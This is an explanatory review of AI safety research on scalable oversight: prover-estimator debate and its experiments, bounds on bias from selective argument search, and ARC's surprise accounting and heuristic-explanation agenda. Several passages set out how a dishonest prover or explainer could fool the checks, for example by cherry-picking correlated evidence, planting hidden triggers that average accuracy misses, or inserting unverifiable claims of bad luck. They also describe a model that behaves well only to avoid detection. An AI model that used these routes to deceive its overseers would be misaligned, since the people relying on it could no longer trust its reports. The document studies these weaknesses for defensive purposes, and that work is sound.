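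The proof also doesn't give a usable way to build Bob. It constructs him by repeatedly looking for a test that distinguishes his probabilities from the true answers, then adjusting the probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this procedure "cannot be run", because every step needs the true answers. The theorem shows that a small enough Bob exists, so ordinary training has to find him. They recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent adapted to her current strategy.

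If training reaches an approximate equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds nearly as well as he can, Alice answers almost all questions correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using her average payoff to check whether training has succeeded. But a high payoff is evidence of success only if Bob responds well, since a dishonest Alice could also earn one against a weak Bob.

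An unstable argument can sometimes become stable if Alice supports each claim with several independent pieces of evidence and takes a majority vote. The protocol does not check that the evidence is independent, and the vote can fail if it isn't, so the independence assumption does matter for safety here. For example, three studies that rely on the same faulty dataset may look like three independent votes. A prover could choose studies that share a flaw, which would bring the original selection problem back into the debate.

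### Replies and a first experiment

Barnes replied to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the forum post that accompanied the paper. She praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In her view, the difficulty had always been telling certain honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same, and a protocol can avoid being fooled if it simply ignores every argument that might be obfuscated. The ten-subclaim example supports her objection, because Bob gives the same probabilities to an honest argument that depends on every step as to an obfuscated one. The protocol is an advance for claims with stable arguments, but it is still unclear how many important claims have them.

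In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving added that Bob needs to know what Alice knows. The guarantee assumes that he can use the same model and the same rules of thumb, so it may fail if Alice is a stronger or very different model. In the 3,000-term debate, Alice could secretly calculate every term and keep picking ones that Bob had underestimated. Irving also acknowledged that systematic errors in human judgement could make debate fail even if both models play perfectly, since the last round relies on that judgement.

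In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with the protocol. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, and turned each proposed answer into a claim for the prover to break down. The prover and estimator both started from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Larger commercial models stood in for the human judge and voted on the final subclaims. Guan and Hou trained the estimator after every batch of debates to make its probabilities more accurate, and the prover after every fifth batch.

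Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its calibration fluctuated without steadily improving. The prover barely changed, and its average reward was mostly negative. Runs with models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the prover's subclaims drifted from the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%.

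Guan and Hou blame this failure on a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and do not think it refutes the theory. They call the failure structural rather than a result of small scale, but their evidence doesn't settle that, because all the models were small and the debates were shallow. The prover's reward was also noisy, because the judging models' verdicts were only weakly related to the right answers. They did not test obfuscated arguments, because training had failed even without them. Their experiment shows that the right incentives do not guarantee a well-calibrated estimator, but it leaves open how a competent one would fare against a prover that hides the flaws in its arguments.

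## Limiting what the search can choose

A search can bias an estimate less if it has fewer arguments to choose from. Limiting its options doesn't require training an opponent or knowing how the search chooses. If the limit is tight enough, even the worst possible choice adds little bias.

### Counting the options

Suppose a search passes G one of N candidate arguments. For each candidate, G's error is its estimate minus the true value of Y. Assume that over random draws of Y this error is normally distributed, averages zero and has a standard deviation of at most σ. The worst a search can do is always pick the candidate with the largest error, M. For any positive number t,

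exp(t · E[M]) ≤ E[exp(tM)] ≤ N · exp(t²σ²/2).

The first step holds because the exponential function is convex. The second replaces the largest term with the sum of all N terms, each of which averages at most exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and choosing the best value of t gives E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln N). If b bits are enough to identify the candidate the search picked, then N = 2ᵇ and the bound is σ√(2b ln 2).

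| Bits of choice | Candidates | Bound on the average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.2σ |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.7σ |
| 20 | About a million | 5.3σ |
| 100 | About 10³⁰ | 11.8σ |
| 10,000 | 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 118σ |

The bound grows slowly because a search has to double its options to gain one bit. The bound holds for any search, including an adversary with unlimited computing power, because it depends only on how many different arguments the search could submit. In the example with 2c₁ and 3c₂, the search had two options and σ was 3, so the bound is 3.5, compared with an actual bias of 1.4.

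For the sum of 10,000 signs, σ is 100. A search that can show G any subset of the values has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ options, so the bound is about 11,800, which gives no protection because the error can never exceed 10,000. Showing G all the positive values and no others produces an error of about 5,000, or 50σ.

Suppose the search must report the signs in order and can choose only where to stop. It then has 10,001 options, which lowers the bound to 4.3σ, or about 430. Even a search that looks at every sign before deciding where to stop can raise the estimate by only about 80 on average, because neighbouring stopping points give nearly the same error.

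The candidates do not have to be independent, and a sum of random signs is close enough to normal for the proof to work. But each candidate's error must average zero, and the list of candidates must be fixed before Y is drawn. "Report every positive value" is a single short rule, but its error averages 5,000, so the bound applies to the sets of values a search could report, not to the rules it might use to choose them.

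Choosing the quantity also adds bits. If someone picks Y from about 1,000 candidates and the search then picks one of a million arguments, the two choices total 30 bits, and the bound rises from 5.3σ to 6.4σ.

### Surprise accounting

Another way to restrain a search is to make it pay for each detail it uses. In 2024 the Alignment Research Center proposed a method called surprise accounting, which scores an explanation by adding two costs:

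total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

Surprise and the length of an explanation are both measured in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p), so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. Adding a detail to an explanation is worthwhile only if it reduces the surprise by more bits than it adds to the length.

ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight input bits, all of which feed into both halves of the circuit. Each half is a tree of seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some wires, and a final gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs 1 on all 256 inputs.

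| What the explanation points out | Cost of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is a coin flip. Noting the final OR gate takes 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs 1 three-quarters of the time, so this reduces the surprise of each output to log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits.

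The NOT gates take another 15 bits to describe. Matching wires in the two halves always differ in whether they have a NOT gate in the first layer, and always agree in later layers. This makes the two inputs of the final gate slightly more likely to differ, with a correlation of −0.125, and raises the chance that the gate outputs 1 from 75% to 78.125%. The resulting saving is barely enough to offset the 15 extra bits.

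The benefit comes with the last 7 bits, which record that wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. One half is then the exact negation of the other, and a statement or its negation is always true. The explanation is now a proof, although surprise accounting does not require one.

To check roughly whether an explanation is missing something, ARC also suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. Someone would need to test about 2²³ (eight million) random circuits to find one with all 23 bits of this pattern. Without the last pattern, the total is still 107 bits, which would strongly suggest further structure, because nobody could have searched through 2¹⁰⁷ circuits to find this one. In fact, ARC had built the circuit by choosing one half at random and negating it, so there was nothing more to find.

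The bit counts depend on which alternatives the circuit is compared with. ARC counted 1 bit for an OR gate because it assumed that AND and OR were equally likely. If XOR were a third equally likely possibility, the count would be 1.6 bits. ARC acknowledged that this choice of alternatives is somewhat arbitrary and is an obstacle to a formal definition.

Surprise accounting would discourage the selective search over the 10,000 signs. By default, the sum has about a 16% probability of being above 100. Showing 100 positive values raises that to about 50%, which reduces the surprise by 1.7 bits. But each value was a coin flip, so the explanation takes 100 bits. An honest calculation of the first 100 values would also take 100 bits, so counting bits does not distinguish honest calculations from selective ones. It also does not correct G's estimate if G receives the selected values anyway.

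### Charging for length in the definition of soundness

Under the soundness condition in the 2022 paper, supporters of a true statement can use replies of any length to restore its probability. Christiano and colleagues also conjecture a version that takes the length of the reply into account.

It is natural to allow a statement of k bits about k bits of surprise, including the reply. There are 2ᵏ such statements, so if each had a 2⁻ᵏ chance of being true, about one would be true by coincidence, and no explanation of it could do much better than stating that it is a coincidence.

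Christiano and colleagues doubt that penalizing long arguments fully handles cherry-picking. The example of the 10,000 signs suggests one reason. Suppose the sum is positive but critics have shown G every negative sign. If arguments must list values one at a time, supporters need thousands of entries to defend a one-line statement. If the language has a short way to say "calculate every sign", supporters can defend it briefly. But "calculate every positive sign" is then just as short, so a length penalty no longer deters the selective search.

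### One explanation for the whole network

ARC has since changed what it uses arguments for. A 2026 comment on a critic's essay describes the new design. The commenter, who mentions being back at ARC, is probably Paul Christiano. *Returning to ARC* (2026) announces its author's return as executive director, and the *Paul Christiano* profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, gives him that title.

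In the old design, someone chose a quantity Y and then searched for arguments about it. The new design has a family of estimators, Gₘ(Y | π), where m limits how much computation the estimator may use. For a random quantity with no special structure, π can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single π, about as large as the network, that would help with almost any question about the network. ARC would learn π during training, before anyone asks a question. π would leave out unstructured details, because Gₘ could work them out with more computation.

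ARC sets the standard for such an estimator with what it calls the matching sampling principle. Consider a network with parameters θ that takes a question c and an input x. The goal is to estimate its average output over random x. According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator, and every θ has an explanation π of roughly the same length or shorter, that together meet these conditions for any tolerance ε:

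- The estimator takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error, averaged over random questions c, is no larger than that of 1/ε² random samples.
- It is mechanistic, which means roughly that it never assumes unseen inputs behave like the ones it has seen.

With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator has to be as accurate as averaging 10,000 samples, in about the time that sampling takes. The third condition has no formal definition yet.

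ARC's first draft of the principle had no question c, so π could satisfy it just by containing the answer. Random questions prevent this. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible questions, far too many for π to contain all the answers, so it has to describe something that many of the answers have in common.

The principle is only a claim that π exists, so ARC has a "train and explain" version, in which a second algorithm tracks the training run and builds π alongside it. If this worked, training and explaining a network would together take roughly twice as much computation as training alone.

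### Results for random networks

The best evidence for the principle so far comes from the cumulant method that Wu and colleagues developed for wide networks with random weights, for which π is empty. For a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². They proved that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², so its advantage grows with the width. The proof covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU, and it requires ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/n².

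They also tested ReLU networks of width 256, using about 17 billion samples per network to establish the right answers. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm had a mean squared error around 1,000 times lower than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four layers, it was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The current software compares less well with sampling on running time, because minor operations take up most of that time.

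The algorithm did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the network so that it output 1 only when a value exceeded 3, then estimated how often this happened. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the algorithm had a relative error of under 30% on probabilities near two in a million. Sampling with the same amount of computation would usually give an estimate of 0.

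We can learn little about trained networks from these results. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the method's guarantees cover only random networks, and the small network stopped being random as it learned. ARC has methods for other random problems, including random permanents and random logic puzzles, but these don't require a search for an explanation either.

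ARC expects the cumulant method to fail for networks with one hidden layer and a trained output layer, because training can make high-order cumulants the largest ones. It plans to record a compact description of the trained function during training and pass that to the estimator as π. In 2025 it reported substantial progress but no complete solution.

### Choosing the question after the explanation

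Fixing π first removes one source of bias, because a search without access to the question cannot select arguments by their effect on the answer. But this protection depends on the question being random, and the principle guarantees accuracy only on average over questions. With a million possible questions, an estimator could answer all but one exactly and be wrong on the last by 1,000 times the typical error the principle allows. Someone who saw π before choosing the question could pick that one.

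The rate of catastrophe is not a random question. If a hidden trigger affects only one question in a billion, leaving it out of π barely changes the average error, so a search rewarded for average accuracy is under little pressure to find it. The 2026 comment concedes part of this, saying that a very specific question of n bits may need n bits of advice in addition to π. A search would have to supply that advice with access to the question. Under the assumptions of the earlier bound, n bits of choice could shift the answer by at most σ√(2n ln 2), which is small for a short question and large for a long one.

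Counting options gives no useful limit on π itself. If π has a trillion parameters of 16 bits each, the bound is about 4.7 million σ. A relation missing from π would affect every question that depends on that relation, so comparing several answers might not reveal the gap. If developers train the network to lower its estimated rate of catastrophe, they are again selecting on one fixed question.

### When the network itself is a selected case

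Even an honest and complete search has trouble with a network that someone picked because its output is extreme by chance. Suppose each setting of θ gives an unrelated random function from 20-bit inputs to 0 or 1. The average output of such a function is usually within 0.1 percentage points of 50%. But if θ has 1,000 bits and someone picks the setting with the highest average, that average will be about 51.8%. No structure in the function explains this average, which is high only because someone picked the highest of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates.

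An estimator that treats the function as random returns about 50%, an error of 1.8 points. Sampling 10,000 inputs typically gives an error of 0.5 points, so the estimator is less accurate than sampling. ARC proposes that the algorithm watching the training run should detect the selection and record in π that θ is an unlucky case. The estimator has no quick way to check this claim and must accept it unverified.

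This gives up some of G's resemblance to a proof checker. G could verify that the sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5 no matter who supplied the calculation, but it could not verify that a network was unlucky. ARC considers this acceptable because it aims for accuracy on average over training runs and designs the explaining algorithm itself. If a learned model wrote the explanations instead, a false claim of bad luck could change the estimate without failing any check.

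ARC also describes a version in which the estimator can verify π, but it would need |θ| times as much computation, where |θ| is the length of θ. The bound explains this factor, because |θ| bits of selection multiply the squared error by up to about 1.4|θ|, and the squared error of an average is inversely proportional to the number of inputs it covers. In the example, 1,000 times as much computation would allow ten million runs, more than enough to check all 1,048,576 inputs. ARC does not expect the extra computation to be feasible for a large network.

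### How much should an explanation cover?

David Matolcsi, who worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025, doubts that a search would focus on the right things. The center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends the series of posts in which he explains his objections.

Some facts about a network have no explanation inside it. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the words appeared together in its training data, and looking for a deeper reason would be wasted effort. But if a search may also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" without explanation, it could miss a model that behaves well only to avoid detection. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts a search may leave unexplained.

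Explaining everything could be just as bad. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth but has never connected the two. A search rewarded for deeper explanations might start rediscovering the theory of gravity and run out of time before it reached anything relevant to safety. At the time, ARC planned to score explanations so that the search would explain the most important facts first. Matolcsi thought this was necessary for explaining anything interesting, and that nobody knew how to do it.

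One early reply in the comments compared the problem to ordinary training. A network also has limited capacity, and nobody specifies which facts it should memorise and which it should derive from general principles. Reducing the loss settles this, and a good loss for explanations might do the same. The response was that training keeps whatever improves the model's performance. An explanation has to reveal deception even when doing so doesn't improve performance, so it is unclear why the same process would find such an explanation.

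According to the 2026 comment, probably by Christiano, ARC no longer plans to choose which parts of a computation to explain. It aims to explain all the structure that training put into the network, which is why π can be as large as the network. In a chess-playing network, for instance, the estimator should be able to work out how much losing the queen reduces the chance of winning, rather than take the queen's value as a brute fact. Its estimate should also be more accurate than one obtained by playing out games.

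Brute facts would remain only for data from the outside world. According to the comment, ARC would still have to decide which of these facts to model, and the proposal is to learn roughly the ones the network learned. A method that prefers simple facts could accept "Obama follows Barack" as a fact about the data, but it should not accept "This model always behaves well" without an explanation, because that claim is about as complicated as the model.

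This answers Matolcsi's question about where to draw the line inside a computation, but only by setting a harder goal. According to the comment, the changes make the plan look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. A search that must explain everything no longer has to rank its targets, but it still has to find them all with an amount of compute comparable to training. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers it very likely that good explanations exist, but puts the chance that finding them is tractable at less than 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

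Dmitry Vaintrob, another critic who had spent about three months at ARC, had a more basic objection. He thought that logic and statistics were separate subjects and that ARC was mistaken to seek a single language for both. He withdrew this objection in an April 2025 LessWrong post, after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

He was persuaded by the idea that a circuit's surprising behaviour usually has a reason in its code. Suppose a circuit turns 20 input bits into 5 output bits and never outputs 00000. A random function would do this with probability about 2⁻⁴⁸⁰⁰⁰, but a circuit can do it by always setting its last output bit to 1. Other reasons might combine a short proof about one part of the circuit with a statistical estimate for another, so a language for such reasons would need to express both proofs and estimates.

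Vaintrob still thought ARC lacked results strong enough to show that the approach was productive, though he was writing a year before Wu and colleagues published their results. He also expected cryptography to set a firm limit, and doubted that heuristic arguments would be much use against deception hidden as securely as the phrase behind a hash.
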